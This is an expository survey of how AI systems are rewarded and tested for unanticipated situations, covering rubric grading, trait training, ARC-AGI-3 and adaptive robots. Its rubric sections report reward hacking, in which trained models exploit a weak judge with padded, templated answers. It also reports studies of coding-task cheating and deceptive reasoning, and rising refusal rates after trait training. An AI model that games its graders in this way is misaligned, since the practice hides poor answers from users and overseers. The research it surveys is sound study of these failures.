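An answer that meets every criterion except the third scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. If it also recommends a flammable solvent to someone who has mentioned a lit fireplace, it still scores 0.76, because no criterion concerns fire. In another version, which did best overall, the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. A judge that detected the fire risk could then lower its rating.

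Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on a similar number of science questions. Other language models used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria per question for grading answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to a relative 31% higher than a model trained on a judge model's direct ratings. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%.

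A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, shows where some of the improvement came from:

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, without criteria | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

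Writing good criteria evidently requires subject knowledge, some of which came from the reference answers. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists written for each question because it missed common mistakes. The people who write the reference answers and criteria therefore decide most of what counts as good, and the choice of judge affects how those standards are applied.

An important weakness of these results is that Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for training and for their main HealthBench comparison, so their models may partly have learned to score well with that judge without giving better answers. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

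### Higher grades for worse answers

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem with a second judge. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, trained a Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the Qwen model's answers to a separate set of difficult questions. Sonnet cost 20 times as much to run, which is why developers tend to train with the cheaper judge.

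Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge's score fell more steeply in science, from about 68% to 46% by step 600.

An overly strict judge would give low scores throughout, so strictness can't explain why one score fell as the other rose. The stronger judge might still have made new mistakes as the answers changed, but the text of the answers supports its lower scores. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

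In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the judge's errors. Whenever the judge accepted a criterion it had previously marked as unmet, they had three stronger models check the decision. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, the share of these decisions that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a claim the answer never made. With a better judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

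A better judge didn't fix the rubric's omissions, however. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Like the cleaning robot's reward, the rubric gave credit for what was included but didn't penalize some of the damage done by including it. The judges without a rubric were also language models with biases, so their preference isn't conclusive evidence of quality.

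*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers give the judge a known bias and observe how training exploits it. Such judges are known to favour flattery, self-praise and long answers. RAND warns that AI graders also disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, where an overlooked hazard could be most serious.

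As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a template that makes every answer look well organised earns credit only some of the time. In science, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine, the gain was only about two points.

Leaving out criteria at random works less well when they overlap. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which helped further. But quality still declined after its peak in the main comparison, and random removal can't add a criterion that nobody wrote.

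### Measuring what happens

Rewards based on preferences or rubrics usually come before anyone has acted on the answer. In 2025 David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that AI systems should learn much more from the consequences of their actions. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date the start of this "era of experience" to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems by interacting with a proof checker. A proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, so AlphaProof is weak evidence that the approach will work with less reliable signals.

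*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay about the proposal, mentions a health assistant that observes whether its user's sleep improves. Suppose its reward is the hours of sleep that a wristband records. If an apparently harmless supplement keeps people awake, the reward falls even though nobody foresaw the effect. A rubric would have penalised the supplement only if its author or the judge already knew about the problem. Rewards based on measured outcomes therefore have a real advantage over rubrics, because they can correct mistakes that everyone involved shares.

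But if the assistant recommends an addictive sleeping pill, the wristband records more sleep and the reward rises. Whoever chooses the measurements decides what counts as good, and a hazard they didn't list affects the reward only if it changes one of those measurements. Adding heart rate or mood would catch more problems, but someone still has to think of what to add. The reward also can't fall until the harm has happened, which is too late for a robot at the top of the stairs.

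The essay objects that people learn much from one another through language, not only from rewards. Someone who hears that a pill is addictive doesn't have to take it to find out. A training method from Microsoft makes some use of this kind of learning. After an attempt, the model is told what happened and what should change, writes down what it could do better and tries again. It is then trained to produce the successful second attempt from the start. This uses much more information than a single number, but the feedback still has to mention the hazard.

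### Rewarding honesty and caution

A reward could instead encourage habits that are useful in many situations, such as admitting uncertainty or avoiding irreversible steps. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a language model would carry such habits over to situations not covered in its training.

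They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what might go wrong. A language model then wrote conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, an important visit is 50 minutes away and a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots, which would require new software. Under the criteria, a good response proposes the least risky plan that works, such as updating a few robots that are charging, with a way to stop if something goes wrong.

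These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary training data made up the rest. A comparison model had the same starting point and the same amount of computing power but used only ordinary data. Both were tested on 53 independent evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, medical advice and other topics. The model with trait training did better on 44 of them, and its average result across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points better. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed a statistically significant decline.

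The researchers also trained a model on trait conversations about health alone and tested it on other subjects. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations. On these four, a higher score means better behaviour:

| Evaluation | Comparison model | Model with health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
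| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The coding result is more striking because the trait conversations had nothing to do with code, but a score of 0.400 is still consistent with a lot of cheating. Transfer also worked in the other direction. A model whose trait conversations excluded health and science gave better answers about physical and mental health.

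To find out whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the rewards. As Jose and Stastny found with cheating, rewards in one area affected conduct in others, but here the conduct improved.

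Some of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when scored only on questions that both models had answered. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations, though by only 3.6 points on average.

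In one example, a user who planned to stop taking benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, said she didn't need a doctor and asked only for calm films to watch. The comparison model recommended some. The model with trait training first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and advised her to ask a professional about reducing the dose safely, then suggested films. A reward for caution can apparently get a model to use what it already knows about a danger the request does not raise, even if nobody wrote a criterion for that danger.

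That would help with hazards that other people have described, but the experiment did not test whether a model can recognise one that nobody has described. Researchers designed the evaluations to look for failures they already knew about. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests of honesty in different fields may depend on the same underlying tendency, which they consider part of their hypothesis as well as a weakness. Most of the published examples are conversations, so they provide little evidence about a system that acts repeatedly on its own in a changing environment. OpenAI trained the models and ran the tests, some of which are internal, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

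Someone also has to choose which traits to train. Jagadeesh and colleagues call their traits a starting point for research and say that deciding which values AI should have requires input from society. Anthropic relies more on a written constitution that explains the values it wants its models to have. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* says that nobody has directly compared the two approaches.

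### How much depends on checking

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It states that a task is easier to train AI to do the easier its results are to check. He lists five conditions that make checking useful for training:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
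4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

Wei's example of a task that fails these conditions is designing a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this is healthy. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key. Rubrics attempt this for open-ended work. They make checking fast and produce a ranking, but the Scale AI studies show that they can fail the fourth condition badly once a model learns during training to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

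The law fits the progress in Go, mathematics and programming well. Wei also cites as evidence that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he says a benchmark that wasn't easy to check would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few of the hard-to-check tasks that could have contradicted the law.

A reliable check is also not enough if attempts are costly or dangerous. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without harm. A town can easily check whether its flood defences held, but it can't repeat the flood a million times with different defences. Wei's second and third conditions cover the speed of checking, but not the cost or danger of each attempt.

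Scientific theories often can't be checked quickly either. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Ancient astronomers could not see this shift, and Friedrich Bessel first measured it convincingly in 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. In 1543, a reward for correct predictions would have given little reason to prefer Copernicus's theory to Ptolemy's.

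A method that has just succeeded can fail on a similar problem. In 1846 astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unknown planet, and they found Neptune. They explained similar irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way and searched for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Astronomers could not have found this explanation by checking the candidates they had, because it was not among them.

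Optimists can reply that a system doesn't need a check for every new task if what it learns on other tasks carries over. The trait experiment is the best support for this view so far, and the rubric-trained models' improvement on a multiple-choice test also supports it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes a study in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

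People who build training tasks are less confident. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of Scale AI said there was proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations." To train a model to use banking websites, for example, developers build simulated versions that cover almost every step they can think of. Scale sells this kind of work and would lose business if models needed less of it, but its published tests provide some support for Rane's caution.

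In August 2026, Scale Labs reported tests of 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. Every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence justified. In up to one in five correct verdicts, the system had relied on an explicitly forbidden investigation. A reward based only on the final verdict would have counted these as successes. In a May study, Scale Labs found that coding agents given incomplete instructions had learned to ask good questions, but not to recognise when they needed to ask.

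## Tests whose rules were kept from the builders, 2019 to 2026

Suppose an engineer learns that her cleaning robot's next test will be in a house with a staircase. She adds a sensor that detects drops, and the robot passes. The robot had never encountered a staircase, but it passed only because she knew about the test. To find out whether a system can handle a surprise by itself, testers have to hide the surprise from its builders too.

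Builders can unintentionally spoil a test by trying ten versions of a program on the same unusual situations and publishing the best one. This selects the program for those situations, even if none of the ten versions trained on them. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) calls an experiment "double-blind" when one team develops the system and an independent team chooses the changes and runs the tests.

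Keeping a test's exact questions secret may not be enough to make it unfamiliar to a model. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC, a series of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, keeps the official puzzles private, but a developer can generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, reports a sign that models had learned a lot about the older puzzles. In its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the numbers in ARC's own colour code, which the testers' instructions did not mention. Whether or not Google trained for the test deliberately, the puzzles were no longer a surprise, so a test-setter has to hide the kind of problem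 as well as the answers.

### A programme of secret changes

In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). It aimed to create AI systems that act effectively when something violates the assumptions behind them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) reports that DARPA divided the participants into one group that built programs to generate novelties and another that built agents to deal with them. The agents had to react as soon as a change appeared, and their builders could not withdraw them for retraining.

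A working group in the programme sorted possible novelties into eight levels. The examples in the last column apply them to the cleaning robot:

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | An ember lies on the rug |
| 2. Agents | Things with a will of their own | The owner gets a puppy |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | The puppy learns to press the robot's off switch |
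| 4. Relations | How things stand to one another | The charger now stands on a box |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Two children roll a ball back and forth across the room |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | The building has no electricity in the afternoon |
| 7. Goals | What other agents want | The puppy starts to hunt the robot instead of avoiding it |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | A pipe bursts |

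The programme was to begin with novel objects and work up to novel rules, goals and events in its third phase. The hierarchy is useful because it separates kinds of novelty, and a system that copes with a new object may fail when a rule changes. But level 7 covers only the goals of other agents, and no level covers omissions in the tested system's own goal.

SAIL-ON scored noticing a change separately from coping with it. A single score would not show which of the two a system had managed. The cleaning robot might cope with a thicker carpet without noticing it, if its motor always pushes as hard as it needs to. It might also detect a burst pipe but fail to respond usefully.

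### One hundred games of Monopoly

One of the programme's test beds was Monopoly, a board game in which players buy properties and charge one another rent until only one is still solvent. Kejriwal and Thomas built a simulator called GNOME that can change the game in hundreds of ways, and they give an example of how much a small change can matter. A player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them, and the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are the only blue ones. Turning both lime green, a colour no other property has, changes nothing important. But if only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can start building at once, and so can the owner of Park Place.

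GNOME's changes fall into three types. An *attribute novelty* changes a feature of something familiar, such as its colour or rent. A *class novelty* introduces a new kind of thing, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel. A *representation novelty* changes how the game is laid out, for example by scrambling the order of the squares.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe the agent that did best on most measures in an independent evaluation. It looks only one move ahead, because dice, cards and three opponents make longer plans unreliable. For each possible move, it estimates the value of the resulting position:

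value = property owned + expected rent soon + expected rent later + value of the best colour set

The last term is the rent that a complete set could bring, halved for each property the agent still lacks. If a full set of three would bring in $800, owning two counts for $400 and owning one counts for $200. The agent reads the size of the set from the current board, so if a secret change means that two properties now complete the set, and the possible rent stays the same, owning one counts for $400 without anyone rewriting the formula.

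The agent also records what it expects, such as rents, prices and the chance of each roll, and updates its formula when the game differs from those expectations. For example, it might start with as much confidence that a die is fair as if it had already seen each face ten times. If 30 of the next 60 rolls are sixes, it estimates the chance of a six as (30 + 10)/(60 + 60), or one in three. It then recalculates where players are likely to land and what each property is worth.

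Two further rules limit its spending. It rejects any move expected to leave it with less than a fixed minimum of cash, and any move after which it could not pay the highest rent it might face in the next round, counting part of what it could raise from its properties. This resembles the worst-case planning of the cautious robot in Lavaland, but here people specified in advance that bankruptcy was the disaster to avoid.

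Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simple programs. The evaluators introduced one change in one of these games, without telling the builders which change or when, and kept it for the rest of the trial. An agent got credit for noticing a change only if it had raised no false alarm earlier. The evaluators also graded the changes by difficulty:

| Change | Trials in which the agent noticed | Games won | Best result by another team |
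|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

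The agent coped well with most changes. It did worst with the hardest new kinds of object and action, winning 28.9% of games. Four equally strong players would each win 25%, so it had lost almost all its advantage. These changes are the closest in the table to an unanticipated risk, because the agent's formula can handle a changed rent but may have no place for a new kind of object.

How often the agent noticed a change had little to do with how well it coped. It detected only 32% of the hardest layout changes but won 81.6% of the games, perhaps because it read the new layout from the board anyway. It noticed the hardest class novelties in 48% of trials, twice the rate of the next-best team, but won fewer games than a rival.

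A high win rate isn't always a sign of adaptation. The agent won more often after some changes than in the ordinary game, which suggests that those changes suited its strategy or hurt its opponents. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not report results for the agent with its monitoring switched off, so it is hard to say how much the monitoring contributed.

The secrecy was also limited, because the builders knew that the size of a colour set, a rent or the order of the squares might change, even though they did not know the exact changes. They designed the agent to watch for extra dice, dice with extra sides and biased rolls. They had therefore partly anticipated the kinds of surprise it faced, which may explain why it did so much better with attributes than with the hardest new classes.

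These results provide little support for learned policies. Two of the first three teams that the evaluators tested with GNOME used techniques such as probabilistic reasoning and planning rather than reinforcement learning. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that the existing reinforcement learning programs for Monopoly would need retraining after even a simple change in rents. They did not test this, but it is plausible for a network that has learned the ordinary rents as a fixed part of the game. Their own agent could respond to a new rent because people had written a formula that included rent as a variable.

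### Games without instructions

In the Monopoly tests, the game and the meaning of winning were at least known in advance. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, withholds even that. It consists of 135 small video games. A model is instructed only to play and win, in a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

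The model receives a 64 × 64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or select a square. In one game, it has to turn a container of paint and dip it in the right position to reproduce a picture in the corner. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers used no words, numbers or recognisable pictures and avoided resemblances to existing games. To check that two of their own games were different, they compared the programs needed to solve them. If one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. They also tested the games with random play, because a level that can be solved by chance doesn't test understanding. They allowed only the easy first levels to be solvable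 by luck.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration, uses 55 others to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones. This separation is stricter than in XLand, where the same generator produced both the training tasks and the held-out tasks.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers accepted it only if at least two completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people solved each game on their first encounter, not that everyone solved every game. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

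The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. For each level, the designers ranked the people who completed it by their number of actions and took the one in the middle as the human baseline. The agent's score for the level is

level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 14, it scores (10/14)², or 51%. If it took 100, it would score 1%, but the official tests stop an agent after about five times the human number of actions to save money, so an agent that completes a level gets at least about 4%. The limit of 1.15 stops a loophole from dominating the result. Without it, an agent that found a two-action trick for a 20-action level would score 100 times as much as a person.

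Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, taking 14 actions on each where the baseline took 10, scores 51% on each of those levels and about 20% for the game (51% of 6/15). However few actions it takes, it can't score more than 40% (6/15) for the game if it completes only those three levels.

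Scoring programs by how many actions they take penalises blind search. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It had no stated goal, so it tried those actions and relied on chance to reach a winning combination. This is a reasonable way to begin when the reward is unknown, but a change on the screen is a poor measure of progress. The program scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

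### Scores from March to September 2026

At the launch, the four leading commercial models all scored 0.5% or less. Six months later, the picture had changed completely:

| Date in 2026 | Model with the best score | Score on the hidden test games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Later in July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
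| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figure for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives those for July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave a second score for Astra, 99.9%, which the model reached with OpenAI's own method for managing its memory.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 early attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. Both models often mistook a new game for an old one such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 guessed that one game might be Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, but the game was about combinations of keys. The model then wasted its actions on rules that did not exist. Knowledge from human writing hindered the models here because they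 were misled by slight resemblances to familiar things.

The models also failed to combine what they had learned. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had learned how to turn the container by its fourth action and how to pour by its sixth, but it never learned that it had to turn the container before pouring to copy the picture.

A third error came from early success. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions by acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The real rules involved pushing and matching shapes, but the level was so simple that the wrong theory worked. The model treated the win as proof, applied the theory to the second level and never recovered. As with the CoinRun program that learned to run right, an exact signal of success reinforced the wrong explanation, although Opus 4.7 formed its theory within a few minutes of play rather than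 over a long period of training.

Later models seem to have done better by writing the rules down. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. Astra described the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. These results showed within months that people were wrong in March to regard the games as beyond language models, and any judgement based on those first scores is out of date.

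### How much the set-up contributed

The two scores for Astra come from the same model playing the same hidden games, but with different harnesses. A *harness* is the software around a model that determines what information it receives and retains. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Both features are part of the company's ordinary service.

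The headline scores came from runs with different amounts of reasoning, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the second. Most of the points it lost in the Standard harness must come from how it stored its reasoning, not from an inability to work out the games. Testing all 55 games in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or about $475 a game. The score does not account for the cost of reasoning.

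GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of the paint game when it retained its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier, so this figure isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but that he found this acceptable if companies reported their settings and costs clearly.

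Letting a model remember its own reasoning seems fair, since a person who forgot most of their thoughts before every move would also struggle. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, and the higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do in normal use.

A harness designed for these games can contain its designers' knowledge of how to win. ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, but neither was among the three games used to build the harness. The result therefore shows that such help can carry over to new games, but very unevenly. It also shows that the model could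 perceive the first game well enough to win, so poor vision did not cause its failure without the harness.

Some later harnesses are more general. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. The program works much like MuZero's learned model of a game, but it is readable code and is built from far less experience. They report scores of 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize has not verified. They also used another model or setting to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

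### Whether the games were still a surprise

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games and rewarded it for exploring, working out rules and correcting mistakes. The Decoder stresses that nobody has shown that Anthropic did this, and that such training would not mean the model had seen the hidden games. But the training would make those games less unfamiliar to the model, and the same concern applies to Astra.

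On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern would fit training on games of the same genre.

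Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the familiar puzzle might not test novelty and that one bad result could be isolated. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while doing far worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. He expects developers to train for ARC-AGI-3 first and for a wider range of puzzles later, as they did with coding tests.

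The gains look real but are probably narrower than the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone suggest. The public and hidden games have limited overlap, so the models probably did not just memorise solutions. They may instead have learned a general habit of trying things, writing down rules and testing them. That habit would be valuable in unfamiliar situations even if it came from practice on similar games, but the evidence that it carries over comes from other puzzles of much the same kind. The Witness results also predate Astra, so they can't show whether the largest improvement was equally narrow.

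This illustrates that any published test of how systems handle surprise is most informative the first time it is used, before builders know what sort of problem to expect. Every later result reflects both the system's ability to adapt and its builders' preparation, and the test-setters need new kinds of games to separate the two again.

### The cost of a wrong guess

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than Monopoly to testing a system without a reward signal, because the model isn't told the goal. But every game has a goal, and looking for it is a known part of the task. Completing a level also gives the model an exact, though rare, signal of success.

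The games also give the model an unusual amount of time and room for error. Nothing changes while the model reasons, so it can continue for as long as its budget allows, and in some games it can undo a move. The first level is deliberately easy, which lets the model learn the controls safely. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that actions can carry risks such as death or loss of progress, but the test accounts for these only through the number of actions used. In Monopoly, a bankrupt agent is out of that game, but it starts the next with the full starting money and has up to 99 more games to adjust to the change.

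Neither test measures damage that does not affect the result. An agent gets the same Monopoly score whether it wins honestly or by exploiting an error in the simulator, unless the evaluators intervene, and no ARC-AGI-3 game deducts points for breaking something the player did not need. Neither test gives credit for stopping safely. A model that stopped and requested help because it was too uncertain to continue a level would score zero on that level, the same as one that kept making mistakes until it ran out of actions.

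The high scores of agents that learn by experimenting may not carry over to dangerous situations. In an unfamiliar game, pushing an object to find out what happens is usually the best first move, and a mistake wastes only one or two actions. If the cleaning robot experimented with an ember in the same way, it would discover the danger only after spreading the ember across the rug.

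## Robots, roads, storms and software flaws, 2015 to 2026

Trial and error can work well for a robot that has just broken a leg, though it is a dangerous way to learn about an ember. A few bad steps do little harm, and the robot can measure whether each new way of walking gets it further than the last.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, describe a six-legged robot that recovers this way. The work appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2015. Engineers usually try to foresee each kind of damage, write a plan for it and add sensors that can identify it. Cully and colleagues instead gave the robot a large collection of gaits before anything broke:

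1. In a simulator, a program makes random changes to gaits, each described by 36 numbers, and measures how far the robot walks in five seconds.
2. It sorts the gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, and keeps only the fastest gait of each type. After 40 million trials, this leaves a map of about 13,000 gaits.
3. When damage slows the real robot down, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed with its own camera.
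4. It corrects the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones, then picks another. It stops once a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted.

After the first attempt, the correction is roughly

new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × error

where the error is the measured speed of the gait the robot tried minus its simulated speed, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose gait A should reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.05, an error of −0.25:

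| Gait | Simulated speed | Similarity to A | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B, which uses the legs much as A does | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| C, which hardly uses the broken leg | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

One failure is enough to rule out B as well, so the robot tries C next.

The researchers shortened a leg, cut power to a leg, removed one leg, or removed two. A standard gait that had moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second then moved it at only 0.03 to 0.05. The robot typically found a replacement in about a minute, after eight attempts, and the new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24. Without the map, a similar search over all 36 numbers found no gait that worked.

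Nobody told the robot which leg was broken, but people had chosen speed as the measure of its performance, and a user had to set how large a drop in speed would start the search.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) built the adaptation into a neural network, using reinforcement learning to train a single controller on about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs and sometimes wheels. The training randomly varied properties such as the robots' weight. The reward favoured following speed commands and staying upright, and penalised jerky or wasteful movement. The controller's memory holds up to about 18 seconds of its own movements, including earlier falls. After training, the controller receives no reward and adjusts only by using this memory.

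The researchers then tried the controller on real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on the other three legs within two or three seconds, although none of the simulated robots had three legs. A wheeled robot began to walk when its wheels locked. A two-legged robot without working ankles fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place until it learned to swing its thighs widely. The paper gives the time for this as 7 to 8 seconds in one place and tens of seconds in another.

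These results from real robots are strong evidence of competence in situations absent from training, but that competence depended on getting useful feedback almost at once. The six-legged robot measured how far it had walked. LocoFormer's controller could detect that its commands no longer had their usual effect, and it had learned in simulation how to respond. Both systems' training covered only movement. If a child were holding a robot's leg, a stronger swing might restore the robot's speed but hurt the child, and none of the robot's measurements would register the injury.

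### Driving practice against copies

A car can't safely use trial and error to recover from its mistakes, so researchers use simulators to train driving policies by reinforcement learning. The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. It trained one policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists through self-play, without demonstrations by human drivers, according to *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a later system. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that Gigaflow varied conditions between runs and used only synthetic maps.

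*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). This is impressive for a policy that had never been shown how people drive, but it was evaluated in self-play, so the other road users were following the same policy.

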